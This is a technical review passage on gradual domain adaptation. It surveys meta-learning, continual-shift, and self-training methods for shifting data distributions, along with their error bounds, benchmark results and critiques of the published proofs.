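Which images to store depends on the goal. In *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Gradually Varying Domains*, Taufique, Jahan and Savakis (2022) sought good accuracy at the end of a gradual change without using source data. They found that keeping only the most recent images worked slightly better than choosing images at random or by the model's confidence. Their explanation is that recent images resemble the incoming batch, so grouping the two together gives better pseudo-labels.

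### Learning how to adapt

In *Learning to Adapt to Evolving Domains*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2020) addressed a problem they called evolving domain adaptation using meta-learning, which trains a model so that its later updates work better. Before deployment, the learner has labelled source data and unlabelled samples from an early part of the target's evolution. It then receives small batches in order. It cannot store them, but must do well on all of them at the end.

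The model consists of shared feature layers, a small adapter and a classifier. Training rehearses deployment in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the adapter φ and classifier W take one gradient step for each target batch i:

(φ, W) ← (φ, W) − η∇[L(source) + d(source, batch i) + λLₘ]

L is the label loss, d is a distance between the model's outputs on the two sets of images, and Lₘ penalises changes from the previous adapter's features. A second network, the meta-adapter, sets how strongly to protect each feature. After a full sequence of batches, the outer loop adjusts the shared layers and the meta-adapter to reduce the source loss, the average distance between the source and the batches, and the largest distance between consecutive batches. Reducing this largest distance makes each step's shift small in the features the model uses. After deployment, the shared layers and meta-adapter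 stay fixed, and only the adapter and classifier change.

Liu and colleagues rehearsed adapting to digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, then tested on ten batches rotated from 120 to 174 degrees, with 100 images for adaptation at each angle. Average accuracy was 35.2%, against 27.0% for the unadapted model. Bobu and colleagues had much better results on rotated digits, but they used over 4,000 images per rotation and had no gap comparable to the one between 60 and 120 degrees. Larger rotations were not always harder in Liu and colleagues' test. The unadapted model's accuracy rose from 17.6% at 120 degrees to 33.3% at 174, probably because digits such as 0, 1 and 8 look similar upside down.

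*Progressive Conservative Adaptation for Evolving Target Domains* built on this method in 2024. The new method keeps a prototype for each class, an average of the class's features. When a new image is clearly closer to one prototype than to any other, that prototype moves towards the image, and the classifier trains on the updated prototypes. A learned mask limits which features can change. Accuracy on the rotated digits rose to 38.0%. On the traffic camera it was 89.7%, compared with 84.0% for Liu and colleagues' method. On predicting gender from American yearbook photographs taken between 1905 and 2013, it was 80.5%, compared with 76.9%.

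Liu and colleagues also proved a bound on error. For this they define d as the largest difference, between two domains, in how often any two models in the class disagree. If d between two points in the sequence is at most α times the time between them, then with probability 1 − δ any one model satisfies

average target error ≤ source error + average d(source, target) + average λₜ + O(α/(δn))

where n is the number of batches. Here λₜ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single model can achieve at time t.

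The bound is on one fixed model's average error over the sequence. It does not account for updates to the model, so we cannot use it to tell whether mistakes in one update make the next one worse. It also contains λₜ, which nobody can measure without target labels. After 60 steps, when the rotating clusters have switched labels, d is zero but any model's error rates on the two domains add up to 100%. λₜ is therefore 1, and the bound allows any error.

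### Short tests with balanced labels

All four 2014–2020 papers on changing targets compared their method with an unadapted model and with a single alignment to all the target data pooled. The first two rows below give average precision, and the last two give accuracy in percent.

| Method | Test | Unadapted | Pooled alignment | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Traffic camera, next 24 hours | 74.4 | 76.4 | 78.5 |
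| Wulfmeier and colleagues | Oxford roads at night | 76.3 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Bobu and colleagues | All eight digit rotations, after the last step | 43.0 | 47.2 | 87.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Digits rotated by 120 to 174 degrees | 27.0 | 32.9 | 35.2 |

Adapting step by step beat pooling in all four cases, but by less than three points in three of them. Bobu and colleagues' method had a larger margin because of replay, without which it scored below pooled alignment. The first two papers measured accuracy only on the current target, while the other two also required the model to stay accurate on earlier ones.

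The test sequences were short. The digit tests had seven and ten targets, and the road test had five sets of images. The traffic-camera stream had up to 2,400 images but covered only five days. Liu and colleagues used 100 batches from one week of the same camera's pictures. None of the four papers proves how error grows with the number of updates, and tests this short could easily miss a slow decline in accuracy.

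Bobu and colleagues also gave every rotation the same mix of digits, which avoids a serious weakness of alignment. If target features have the same distribution as source features, the classifier predicts each label as often on the target as on the source. If half the source scenes are busy but only 10% of night scenes are, a classifier that is perfect on the source will call half the night scenes busy and mislabel at least 40% of the night scenes. More accurate alignment cannot fix this. Small batches make such mismatches more likely, because their label frequencies vary by chance.

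### Past, current and coming domains

Later researchers wanted one system to do well on past, current and future targets. In *Complementary Domain Adaptation and Generalization for Unsupervised Continual Domain Shift Learning*, Cho, Park and Kim (2023) measured accuracy on each domain immediately after the system trained on it, as well as average accuracy on that domain across all earlier stages and across all later stages.

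The system has two models. One specialises in the current domain, and the other is meant to work on any domain. At each new domain, the specialist starts as a copy of the general model, adapts to the domain, and assigns pseudo-labels to its images. The general model then trains on those labels, using heavily altered copies of the images and up to 200 stored examples from earlier domains. A penalty limits how far its predictions move from its previous ones.

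On PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the specialist's accuracy on the current domain was 87.6% when it started from the general model but 83.8% when it started from the previous specialist. Wulfmeier et al. and Bobu et al. had both started from the most recently adapted model. That makes sense if the next target is close to the last one, but less so if the target changes from photos to sketches.

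At the CVPR conference in 2025, Sun and colleagues argued that using one classifier for all domains is a limitation, because the best classifier for photographs may not be the best for sketches. Their system keeps a separate classifier for each domain, estimates which domains a new image resembles, and weights the classifiers' predictions accordingly. It also compares the image with stored examples. The table shows accuracy in percent for Cho and colleagues' system, followed by Sun and colleagues'.

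| Dataset | Current domain | Coming domains | Past domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (4 domains) | 87.6 → 89.7 | 72.2 → 74.2 | 88.8 → 90.7 |
| Digits-five (5 domains) | 92.7 → 94.3 | 77.4 → 79.3 | 87.1 → 88.8 |
| DomainNet subset (6 domains) | 71.0 → 73.5 | 56.2 → 58.8 | 70.9 → 73.4 |

The average gain across all nine scores was 2.1 points, and about half of it came from the separate classifiers. This approach depends on recognising a domain from the image, so it could not distinguish the rotating clusters at step 60 from those at step 0.

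Sun and colleagues also derive an error bound, but only for two domains. Their experiments contain at most five updates, and the domains are separate styles presented in ten different orders, so the changes are not gradual. Neither paper's main comparison includes an unadapted model, so those comparisons don't show how much adaptation helped.

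## 2020: how small steps add up to harmful transfer

In 2020, Wu and He proved a bound on target error that grows with the number of time stamps. They used it to argue that many small steps can end in negative transfer. The argument depends on a distance between domains that takes labels into account.

### A distance that includes labels

The distance, called C-divergence, starts from a class H of candidate models. Each model h classifies some share of the source correctly and some share of the target. The C-divergence is the largest gap between these two shares for any model in the class:

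d_C(S, T) = sup over h in H of | P_S(h(x) = y) − P_T(h(x) = y) |

Mazzetto and Upfal later used the same distance to compare windows of labelled data. On the evenly filled circle, this distance equals the variation distance, so the target is t/60 away from the source after t steps.

A distance computed from the inputs alone stays at zero on the circle. Wu and He prove a lemma about this kind of failure. Suppose the source and target have the same P(x), and a model makes no mistakes on the source. On the target, it will predict the positive label exactly as often as that label occurs in the source. If positives are more or less common in the target, the model's error there is at least

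| P_T(y = 1) − P_S(y = 1) |

This is why even perfect alignment would mislabel so many of the night-time traffic scenes. But the lemma accounts only for changes in label frequency. On the circle, half the labels are positive at every step, so the lemma's minimum error stays at zero even as the real error rises to 100%, while the C-divergence measures the whole change.

If the labelling rule stays the same and only the inputs shift, C-divergence works like a weighted distance between inputs. A region that becomes more common counts heavily if nearly all its inputs share one label, and very little if its labels are evenly mixed.

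A bound for static transfer follows almost directly from the definition. If M is the largest possible loss on one example, then for any model in the class

target error ≤ source error + M · d_C(S, T)

When every mistake has a loss of 1, M is 1 and the bound just restates the definition. Wu and He claim the bound holds for any bounded loss, but their proof replaces the loss with the error rate, which is valid only if all mistakes have the same loss. If missing a tumour has a higher loss than a false alarm, the average loss can rise while the error rate stays constant.

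### Adding up the steps

Let Δ be the largest C-divergence between consecutive domains, including the step from the source to the first target. C-divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so the divergence between two domains is at most the sum of the divergences along the steps between them. Data from k steps ago are therefore at most kΔ away from the current target, and a model's error on them differs from its error on the current target by at most kMΔ.

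At time stamp t + 1, the source is t + 1 steps old and the t past targets are between 1 and t steps old. If all of them get equal weight, the average difference is at most

MΔ · (1 + 2 + … + (t + 1)) / (t + 1) = (t + 2)MΔ / 2

This is the drift term in Wu and He's theorem, which holds with high probability:

error at t + 1 ≤ average error on the source and past targets + (t + 2)MΔ / 2 + sampling error

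For example, if M = 1 and Δ = 0.02, no model's error changes by more than two percentage points per step. The drift term is 0.11 at t = 9 and 0.51 at t = 49. By t = 98 it reaches 1, and the bound gives no information because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

On the even circle, the bound is exact. The unadapted model's error is zero on the source and k/60 on the kth target, so its average over the history is t/120. Adding the drift term, (t + 2)/120, gives (t + 1)/60. This equals the model's actual error on the next target until the line completes its half-turn, so nobody could prove a smaller drift term from the same assumptions.

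For the tight clusters, however, the bound is useless from the first step. A line that passes between each cluster's old and new positions classifies every input correctly before the step and incorrectly after it, so Δ is 1. Yet the line midway between the clusters makes no mistakes for 29 steps. C-divergence depends on the worst model in the class, even if no sensible training method would produce it.

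The drift term grows with t because the theorem weights old and new data equally, which amounts to using a window that never drops data. Applying the static bound to the latest target alone gives a drift term of MΔ, which is 0.02 at every time stamp in the example, but it leaves less data, so the window trade-off applies here too. With 100 labelled examples, the measured error of a fixed model is within about 0.14 of its true error with 95% confidence. Pooling the latest four time stamps halves this margin to 0.07 and raises the drift term to 0.05, which reduces the total from 0.16 to 0.12.

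The theorem has two other weaknesses. The main part of its sampling term averages the separate margins of the domains, so pooling more domains of the same size does not shrink it. The theorem also applies only to a model chosen before seeing the data. A trained model usually fits its training data better than new data, and the theorem has no term for that difference.

### When the source does harm

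Wu and He define negative transfer by comparing what one learning algorithm does with and without the source. If A(S, T) is the model that algorithm A learns from source and target data, and A(∅, T) is the model it learns from target data alone, negative transfer occurs when

ε_T(A(S, T)) > ε_T(A(∅, T))

where ε_T is the error on the target. An algorithm might use the source badly when another would use it well. They therefore define a transfer signature as the smallest difference over G, the set of all learning algorithms:

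TS(T‖S) = inf over A in G of [ε_T(A(S, T)) − ε_T(A(∅, T))]

A signature above zero is supposed to mean that the source is not transferable. Under the literal definition, the signature can never be above zero, because G includes algorithms that ignore the source, for which the difference is zero. The definition needs a smaller set, such as algorithms that must give the source a certain weight.

Their theorem about the signature uses an algorithm of this kind. It picks the model that minimises αε_T + (1 − α)ε_S, where α is the weight on the target, and compares it with the best model in the class for the target. The extra target error is at most

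2(1 − α)M · d_C(S, T)

The factor of 2 comes from replacing the target error with the weighted mixture and then switching back, since each step can add as much as (1 − α)M · d_C. With equal weights and M = 1, a C-divergence of 0.1 limits the harm to 10 percentage points.

Wu and He conclude that a larger C-divergence often goes with more negative transfer. The theorem does not prove this, because it gives only an upper bound on the harm, so even when the divergence is large, the harm can be zero. After one step, the clusters have the largest possible divergence from the source, but the source model is still perfect. Even after 60 steps, when the labels have swapped, the source can be useful, because the source data supply the boundary and one labelled target example is enough to reveal the swap.

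The theorem cannot show that a source helps, either. It compares against the best possible model for the target, which a learner with only a few target labels does not have.

Wu, Manton and colleagues (2021), in *Online Transfer Learning*, found a more exact condition for a simpler problem. The source data arrive all at once, and examples from a fixed target arrive one at a time. The learner starts with a belief about how the target's parameters relate to the source's, and updates it as data arrive. Its regret is its total extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true target distribution. For distributions with a single parameter and a logarithmic loss, using the source eventually changes the total regret by

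log( ω̂(θ_T) / ω(θ_T | θ_S) )

Here θ_S and θ_T are the true source and target parameters. ω̂(θ_T) is the density the learner assigns to the true target value without the source, and ω(θ_T | θ_S) is the density it assigns to that value given the source. If the source doubles the density, the regret falls by log 2, or 0.69, and if it cuts the density to a tenth, the regret rises by 2.3. The harm occurs because the learner is wrong about how the two domains are related, so a distant source does no damage if the learner understands the relation.

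The change in regret is a fixed total, so its effect per example shrinks as target data accumulate. A target that moves at every time stamp may not provide enough examples for the effect to shrink much. Wu (2025), in *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, still describes assessing transferability reliably as a challenge.

### TransLATE

Wu and He also propose an algorithm, TransLATE, that aligns consecutive domains. It is based on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the input from them. Training minimises

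classification loss + estimated C-divergence − λ · autoencoder fit

The last term rewards the autoencoder for assigning high probability to the data. TransLATE estimates and reduces the C-divergence with an adversarial domain classifier like Ganin and Lempitsky's, but its features encode the label along with the image. Aligning these features should therefore match threes in one domain with threes in the other, not just the two sets of images as a whole.

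The algorithm works through the targets in order:

1. Train on the source and the first target, aligning the two.
2. Use the resulting classifier to give pseudo-labels to the unlabelled examples in the current target.
3. Train on the current target and the next one, aligning those two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new target.

TransLATE does not use the source directly after the first round, so it relies on the latest domain, whereas the theorem averages over the whole history. Relying on the latest domain avoids the growing drift term, but TransLATE also trains on its own pseudo-labels, and the theorem does not account for mistakes in them. In the noise experiments, 100 true labels from each target help correct those mistakes.

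The main experiment used SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as the source. The 11 targets were MNIST digits, starting with clean images and then adding increasing adversarial noise, small changes designed to make a classifier fail. Wu and He compared TransLATE with a direct version that aligns the source with the current target in one step, and with a network trained on only the 100 target labels. The table gives accuracy in percent on the last target. USPS is another set of handwritten digits.

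| Source and target | Unadapted | 100 target labels only | Direct from source | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to noisy MNIST | 7.6 | 75.1 | 70.1 | 96.6 |
| MNIST to noisy USPS | 2.9 | 83.8 | 87.1 | 97.2 |
| USPS to noisy MNIST | 11.8 | 76.0 | 87.7 | 91.9 |
| SVHN to MNIST rotated by 90 degrees | 13.9 | Not reported | 83.2 | 88.0 |

In the first experiment, TransLATE's accuracy never fell below 93.9%. The direct version dropped from 96.2% on clean digits to 62.0% on the ninth target, ten points below the network trained without the source. From the seventh target onwards, all five earlier adaptation methods in the comparison also did worse than that network. These results are better evidence of negative transfer than the bound, because they measure the harm. But in the other two noise experiments, the direct version beat the network trained on 100 labels at every time stamp,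 even though the unadapted model was almost always wrong by the end, so a large cumulative shift evidently does not always make the source harmful.

Adversarial noise is also an odd way to simulate natural change. A network trained on all the target labels improved from 98.9% to 99.7% as the noise increased. Wu and He computed the noise from each image's true label, so it probably contains information about that label. Rotation is a more natural change, and TransLATE beat the direct version by about five points at 90 degrees.

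None of these experiments tests the cumulative bound. The paper compares bounds numerically only once, on synthetic data, where the static version was much tighter than an older bound.

### The cost in labels

The main limitation is that estimating C-divergence requires labels from the target, and a few may not be enough. With 100 labeled target examples and 95% confidence, one sampling term alone adds 0.48 to the static error bound. Testing a finished model on the same 100 examples would estimate its error to within about 0.14.

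TransLATE makes up for the shortage with pseudo-labels, but these can hide the change that the distance should measure. On the even circle, a C-divergence computed from the old line's pseudo-labels is zero at every step.

Wu and He acknowledge the problem in their appendix. In their static tests, negative transfer was more likely when the target had no labels, and they conclude that some target labels are necessary to characterise it. On the rotating clusters, a few labels largely prevented an adversarial method from matching the positive cluster with the negative one.

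*Algorithms and Theory for Supervised Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) accepts this cost and assumes labels all along the path to a fixed final target. It describes its learning bound, which does not depend on the learner's algorithm, as the first for that problem. In its experiments, the new method did better on the final target than Liu and colleagues' meta-learning method. The paper attributes this to the methods' different goals, since the older one is also designed to avoid forgetting.

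### Later bounds and methods

*A Unified Meta-Learning Framework for Dynamic Transfer Learning* (Wu and He, 2022) also lets the source change over time and assumes no labels in the target. Its new theorem includes a term for the flexibility of the model class, so it covers trained models. The drift term still grows with the number of past time stamps, N. It is the largest per-step shift multiplied by (N + 2)/2, plus a similar term for changes in the labelling rule. The labelling term disappears if the distance is C-divergence.

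This factor appears to be too small. The proof treats the move from the first target to the newest as one step, but it takes N steps. Counting all of them gives a factor of N + 1/2, about twice the published one for a long sequence. If no step exceeds 0.02, the drift term after 49 time stamps is 0.99, while the published formula gives 0.51.

The accompanying method, L2E, splits the sequence into pairs of consecutive domains and learns a starting model that can adapt from one domain to the next in a few gradient steps. Since the target has no labels, L2E uses pseudo-labels and keeps the 80% the model is most confident about. The main experiments measured distance from features without using labels, so they lost the advantage of C-divergence.

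On four image tasks with six target time stamps each, L2E was 52%, 89%, 66% and 44% accurate on the newest target, compared with 50%, 86%, 64% and 40% for TransLATE. A method that treated all the past domains as separate sources, ignoring their order, came close to TransLATE on most tasks and beat it on one. Removing the past targets had a much larger effect, reducing L2E's accuracy on the hardest task from 44% to 21%.

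In *EvoluNet*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) objected that the 2022 bound is too sensitive to outliers because it averages past errors, including any bad failure at a single time stamp. They studied graph data, such as networks of books or films connected by shared reviewers, and replaced the average with the lowest combined source and target error at any one time stamp. However, their drift term is 3T/2 times the largest per-step distance, where T is the number of time stamps, so it also grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The two bounds are hard to compare numerically because they use different distances. EvoluNet beat earlier methods by up to 12.1%.

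One sudden jump can also make bounds based on the largest step useless. Wu and He (2022), in *Dynamic transfer learning with progressive meta-task scheduler*, replaced the chain of consecutive steps with a weighted sum over all pairs of time stamps, so a learner can give little weight to pairs separated by the jump. The drawback is an extra term, λ, which is the total error over all domains of the single model that minimises that total. On the even circle, λ passes 1 with only 16 domains.

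Their method, L2S, gives the most weight to pairs whose inputs look similar. The weighting requires no labels, but it would favour pairing steps 0 and 60 of the rotating clusters, whose labels are opposite. *Domain Adaptation with Dynamic Open-Set Targets* (2022), a separate paper by the same researchers, addresses targets in which new classes appear over time.

Wu and He tested L2S on MNIST digits that rotated by another 10 degrees at each of 35 time stamps, with 32 images per time stamp. By the last time stamp, the digits were nearly upright again. The unadapted model classified all 32 of those images correctly, although it averaged only 44% on the earlier targets. A bound that adds up the 35 steps would have allowed a large error on the last target, even though that target was close to the source.

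In a second version, the researchers shuffled the last 18 time stamps so that the rotation jumped around. L2E's accuracy on the newest target fell from 96.9% to 62.5%, while L2S's fell only from 100% to 96.9%, a difference of one image. Kumar and colleagues' gradual self-training scored lowest on the smooth sequence, classifying two of the 32 images correctly. Wu and He suggest that its errors accumulated over the long sequence.

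## 2020: self-training through gradual change

Wu and He's bounds limit how much a model's error can differ between domains, but they don't cover what happens when a model trains on its own incorrect predictions. Kumar and colleagues analysed this in the same year, asking whether many small updates are better than one large one. A small shift is easier to adapt to, but every update can add error, so a long series of updates might produce a worse model than adapting directly to the target.

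### The algorithm

Gradual self-training needs labelled source data and a stream of unlabelled examples in the order in which the distribution changed. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the source data.
2. Take the next window of unlabelled examples (2,000 in the image experiments).
3. Use the current model to give each of them a pseudo-label.
4. Drop the 10% with the least confident predictions.
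5. Train the model on the rest as if the pseudo-labels were true, with regularisation, which limits how sharply the model's output can change.
6. Return to step 2 until the stream ends.

Kumar and colleagues chose the number of training passes using only held-out source images, so no target labels entered through the tuning.

### Measuring how far points move

The pseudo-labels are reliable only if the examples have not moved far since the last update. Wasserstein distances measure this kind of movement. Imagine one distribution as a pile of soil and another as the shape that the soil should end up in. Each plan for moving the soil has an average carrying distance, and the most common Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the smallest average that any plan can achieve. Kumar and colleagues use a stricter version, W∞, which depends on the longest move in the plan:

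W∞(P, Q) = inf over f of ( sup over x of ‖f(x) − x‖ )

Here f is any map that turns distribution P into Q. If all the points start in one place and 1% of them move 10 units away, W₁ is 0.1 but W∞ is 10.

In this section, the per-step shift ρ is the larger of two W∞ distances, one for the positive examples and one for the negative ones. It measures shifts such as the rotation of the clusters by only 3 degrees a step.

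### How a margin protects the labels

A linear model computes a score, w·x + b, and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. Regularisation keeps the length of w at or below a limit R, so moving an input by a distance ρ changes its score by at most ρR. The analysis uses the ramp loss, where m is the score multiplied by the true label (+1 or −1):

r(m) = min( max(1 − m, 0), 1 )

A point on the wrong side of the boundary has a loss of 1. The loss is zero only if the point is on the correct side and its score has an absolute value of at least 1. Such a point is at least 1/R from the boundary, a distance called the margin.

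If a model has zero loss and every point then moves by less than 1/R, no point crosses the boundary and every pseudo-label is correct. If some model can separate the moved points with the full margin, training on enough of these labels will produce one. The same reasoning then applies to the new model and the next move.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with one positive point at (1, 1) and one negative point at (−1, −1), with R = 1. The source model uses only the second coordinate. For the positive point, this coordinate falls from 1 to 1/3 and then to −1/3, and the negative point mirrors it. After these two steps, the unadapted model misclassifies both points. Self-training directly on the final data does not help, because all the pseudo-labels are wrong.

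After one step, however, the source model still classifies both points correctly, with scores of 1/3 and −1/3. To bring the scores back to at least 1 in size, the retrained model must rely more on the first coordinate, which does not change. The next move has length 2/3, so it reduces the size of each score by at most 2/3, and the retrained model still classifies both points correctly.

### The cost of one step

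Most models start with some loss. Let L be the old model's ramp loss before the shift, and α* the lowest loss that any model in the class can reach on the new domain. The main theorem of Kumar and colleagues limits the loss after one round of self-training. The proof has three parts:

1. A point can receive a wrong pseudo-label only if its value of m before the shift was at most ρR. Each such point had a loss of at least 1 − ρR, so they make up at most L/(1 − ρR) of the data.
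2. The best model for the new domain has loss α* on the true labels, so its loss on the pseudo-labels is at most α* + L/(1 − ρR). Training picks a model that fits the pseudo-labels at least as well, apart from sampling error.
3. Scoring that model on the true labels adds at most another L/(1 − ρR).

Together these give

new loss ≤ gL + α* + (4BR + √(2 ln(2/δ))) / √n, where g = 2/(1 − ρR)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of unlabelled examples, and B² is a limit on the average squared length of the inputs. In the published version, Kumar and colleagues extend the theorem to non-linear models, including neural networks, as long as moving an input by one unit never changes the score by more than R.

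Repeating the argument for T steps, with a starting loss α₀ no smaller than α*, gives a bound of g^(T+1) times the sum of α₀ and the sampling error. Because g is at least 2 even for tiny shifts, the bound at least doubles with each step. With unlimited data, g = 2 and a starting loss of 1%, the bound is 64% after five steps and 128% after six, at which point it is no longer informative. If each step instead uses up half the margin, g is 4 and the bound is uninformative after three steps.

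Limited data weaken the bound further. A linear model can separate two equally common classes with the full margin only if BR is at least 1. With BR = 1, 2,000 unlabelled examples per step and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone is 0.15. The accumulated bound then exceeds 100% within three steps, even if the source model is perfect.

### Can the loss really grow this fast?

Kumar and colleagues showed with an example that exponential growth is possible. The inputs lie on a line, and the model's boundary is at 0. Half the data are negative examples at −10, and most of the positive examples are at 1. A few positives, say 1% of all the data, have already crossed to the negative side. More positives follow in rounds of two steps, moving first from 1 to 0.5 and then across the boundary. The model labels the crossed points negative and trains on those labels, so the boundary stays at 0 while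 the number of crossed points grows.

The paper's numbers need a small correction. It puts the crossed points at −0.1, but a boundary at −0.5 would then fit the first set of pseudo-labels better than the boundary at 0, so self-training would correct its mistakes. The example works if the crossed points are at −0.45 and the number of points that cross in each round is slightly less than 0.9 times the number that have already crossed. The error then grows by a factor of almost 1.9 every two steps, from 1% to nearly 25% after ten steps. A boundary at −5 would classify every point correctly throughout, but it fits the pseudo-labels worse than the boundary at 0.

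Kumar and colleagues call their bound tight, but only its exponential form is. In the corrected example, the longest move is 0.95 and the margin is 1, so the theorem allows the loss to grow by a factor of 40 per step. The example also doesn't show collapse, because the boundary never moves and the unadapted model makes the same mistakes.

Repeated self-training can make a model worse even if the distribution does not change, but the loss after T rounds is at most (T + 1)α₀, where α₀ is the starting loss. For a starting loss of 1%, the bound is 7% after six rounds. The proof relies on the loss that the model would have if all its own labels were correct, which measures how much of the data lies close to the boundary. This quantity starts at no more than α₀ and never increases while the distribution stays the same, and each round can add no more than this amount to the true loss. When the distribution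 shifts, new points keep arriving near the boundary, and the argument fails. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) proved a bound that grows linearly with T even with shifts.

### A case where errors do not build up

Kumar and colleagues prove that, under stronger assumptions, gradual self-training finds the best possible boundary at every step. The proof covers two classes that form round Gaussian clouds of equal size, centred at μ and −μ. The best boundary passes through the origin, perpendicular to the line between the centres, so the best weight vector points along μ.

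The centres must stay at least a distance D from the origin and move by at most D/4 per step. The best weight vector, scaled to length 1, then moves by at most 1/4. If the first model is within 1/4 of the best weights for the source, it is within 1/2 of the best weights for the next domain. Each update searches only within 1/2 of the current weights, and minimises a loss that favours keeping the unlabelled data far from the boundary. Kumar and colleagues show that the next domain's best weights are the only minimum in this region, so the update removes any error from the previous step.

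The restriction to nearby weights matters because the loss has other minima, some of which correspond to bad classifiers. The centres have to stay apart because, as with the rotating clusters, unlabelled data cannot be used to tell whether the two classes have swapped places.

This result assumes unlimited unlabelled data and an update that finds the exact minimum. Kumar and colleagues do not prove that ordinary self-training reaches that minimum. The Gaussian shape also rules out the movement in the exponential example, where a few points cross the boundary but the rest of their class does not.

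### Tests on digits, portraits and forests

The main experiments used three datasets. One of them, Rotating MNIST, has 5,000 labelled training digits rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, 42,000 unlabelled digits whose rotation rises steadily from 5 to 60 degrees, and 2,000 test digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Each digit appears at only one angle, so the model cannot track an individual image across angles. Splitting the unlabelled digits into windows of 2,000 gives 21 steps of about 2.6 degrees each.

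Portraits is the set of yearbook photographs labelled by gender. The source is the first 2,000 images, from 1905 to 1935, split evenly between training and validation. The next 14,000, up to 1969, are the intermediate data, and the following 2,000, up to 1973, are the target. In the third dataset, Cover Type, the task is to predict the type of forest at a location from 54 features. Kumar and colleagues sorted its examples by distance from water, with 50,000 in the source, 400,000 in the intermediate data and 50,000 in the target.

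They compared gradual self-training with an unadapted model, repeated self-training on the target alone, and repeated self-training on all the unlabelled data combined. The "oracle" is a reference model given true labels that the other methods do not receive. The table shows target accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Rotating MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|
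| Unadapted | 31.9 | 75.3 | 62.8 |
| Self-training on the target only | 33.0 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| Self-training on pooled data | 38.0 | 78.9 | 64.3 |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9 | 83.8 | 70.4 |
| Oracle | 91.5 | 92.3 | 79.6 |

On the digits, target-only self-training used as many images in total as gradual self-training and ran for as many rounds, but all its images came from the target. The 55-point difference therefore comes from the intermediate angles. Pooling also used those angles but ignored their order, and it gained only six points over the unadapted model.

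Gradual self-training closed 94% of the gap between the unadapted model and the oracle on the digits, but only 50% on Portraits and 45% on Cover Type. Its advantage over target-only self-training on Portraits also shrank from seven points to three when the models trained for 50% more passes, because target-only accuracy rose to 80.7% while gradual self-training stayed at 83.9%.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the digit and portrait tests with windows of 1,000 images, which doubled the number of steps. Gradual self-training scored 90.4% on the digits and 83.8% on Portraits, at least as well as before. The theorem gives a far weaker guarantee here, because every extra step at least doubles the bound. The digit sequence is far too long for the bound to be informative with either window size. The experiments suggest that gradual self-training can work well over about 20 to 40 steps, but the theorem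 doesn't explain why.

Keeping the least confident 10% of examples instead of filtering them out lowered accuracy to 80.3% on the digits and 81.7% on Portraits. The method still beat the alternatives, which without the filter reached at most 33% on the digits and 78% on Portraits.

### Why regularisation and hard labels matter

Gradual self-training needs regularisation however much data is available. Regularisation usually prevents a model from overfitting a small dataset, so it matters less as the data grow. In self-training, however, the pseudo-labels are the current model's own predictions, so the model already fits all of them. If its weights can grow without limit, scaling them up makes every score large and brings the loss to zero without moving the boundary. If the weights are limited, the loss falls only when the boundary moves away from nearby points, which restores the margin.

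Hard labels are needed for a similar reason. A soft label keeps the model's probability, for example an 80% chance that an image is positive. The usual loss for such labels is lowest when the new model also outputs 80%, so the old model is already optimal. After the label is rounded to "positive", an output of 80% no longer minimizes the loss, so training can change the model. Kumar and colleagues call this rounding "label sharpening".

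They tested both claims on neural networks by changing one ingredient at a time.

| Version of gradual self-training | Rotating MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| With regularisation and hard labels | 83.8 | 82.6 | 73.5 |
| Without regularisation | 45.8 | 76.5 | 70.7 |
| With soft labels | 44.1 | 80.1 | 63.2 |

The first row differs from the main results because these tests started from an unregularised source model. The networks were regularised with dropout, which randomly switches off features during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales them, whereas the theory limits the weights directly. The results support the theory's prediction but do not test its exact mechanism.

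Another experiment tested whether more data could replace regularisation. It rotated the same set of digits by 3 degrees at each of 20 steps. Without regularisation, increasing the set from 2,000 to 20,000 digits did not improve accuracy, which went from 55.7% to 55.1%. With regularisation, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 87.4%.

The theory also depends on the ramp loss, which never exceeds 1. The more common hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0), has no upper limit, so a few mislabelled points far from the rest can keep the boundary from moving while the other points cross it. In an example by Kumar and colleagues, this makes every prediction wrong after two steps. The example does not account for how hard each loss is to minimise, and they note that the hinge loss is much easier to minimise and so tends to work better in practice.

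Some later comparisons understate how well the original method works. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, list gradual self-training at 83.8% on the digits and 82.6% on Portraits. These figures match the original results for an unregularised source model, but the main experiment reached 87.9% and 83.8%. Huang, Cao and colleagues' own method, which learns a smooth path between the features of neighbouring domains, reached 97.0% and 87.6%. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) list the same two baseline figures in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, and their method reached 97.6% and 87.1%. But they rotate the digits by only 45 degrees, so their 97.6% is not comparable with results at 60 degrees.

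### What "gradual" has to mean

Gradual self-training failed on the digit sequence that mixes in more target images at each step. The source and target were the same as in the main test, but the intermediate domains had no images rotated by angles between those of the source and target. In the first of 20 domains, 5% of the images were rotated by 55 to 60 degrees and the rest by 0 to 5 degrees, and the share of strongly rotated images then rose by five percentage points per domain. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for self-training on the target alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

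W∞ distinguishes the mixed sequence, where self-training fails, from the one that turns every image gradually. In the mixed sequence, some images have to make almost the whole turn in a single step. The source model mislabels most of these images when they first appear, and later windows add more of them. The average movement per step cannot explain the failure, since turning every image by 2.75 degrees and turning one image in 20 by 55 degrees give the same average. Variation distance does not predict it either, since each step of the mixed sequence changes only 5% of the distribution.

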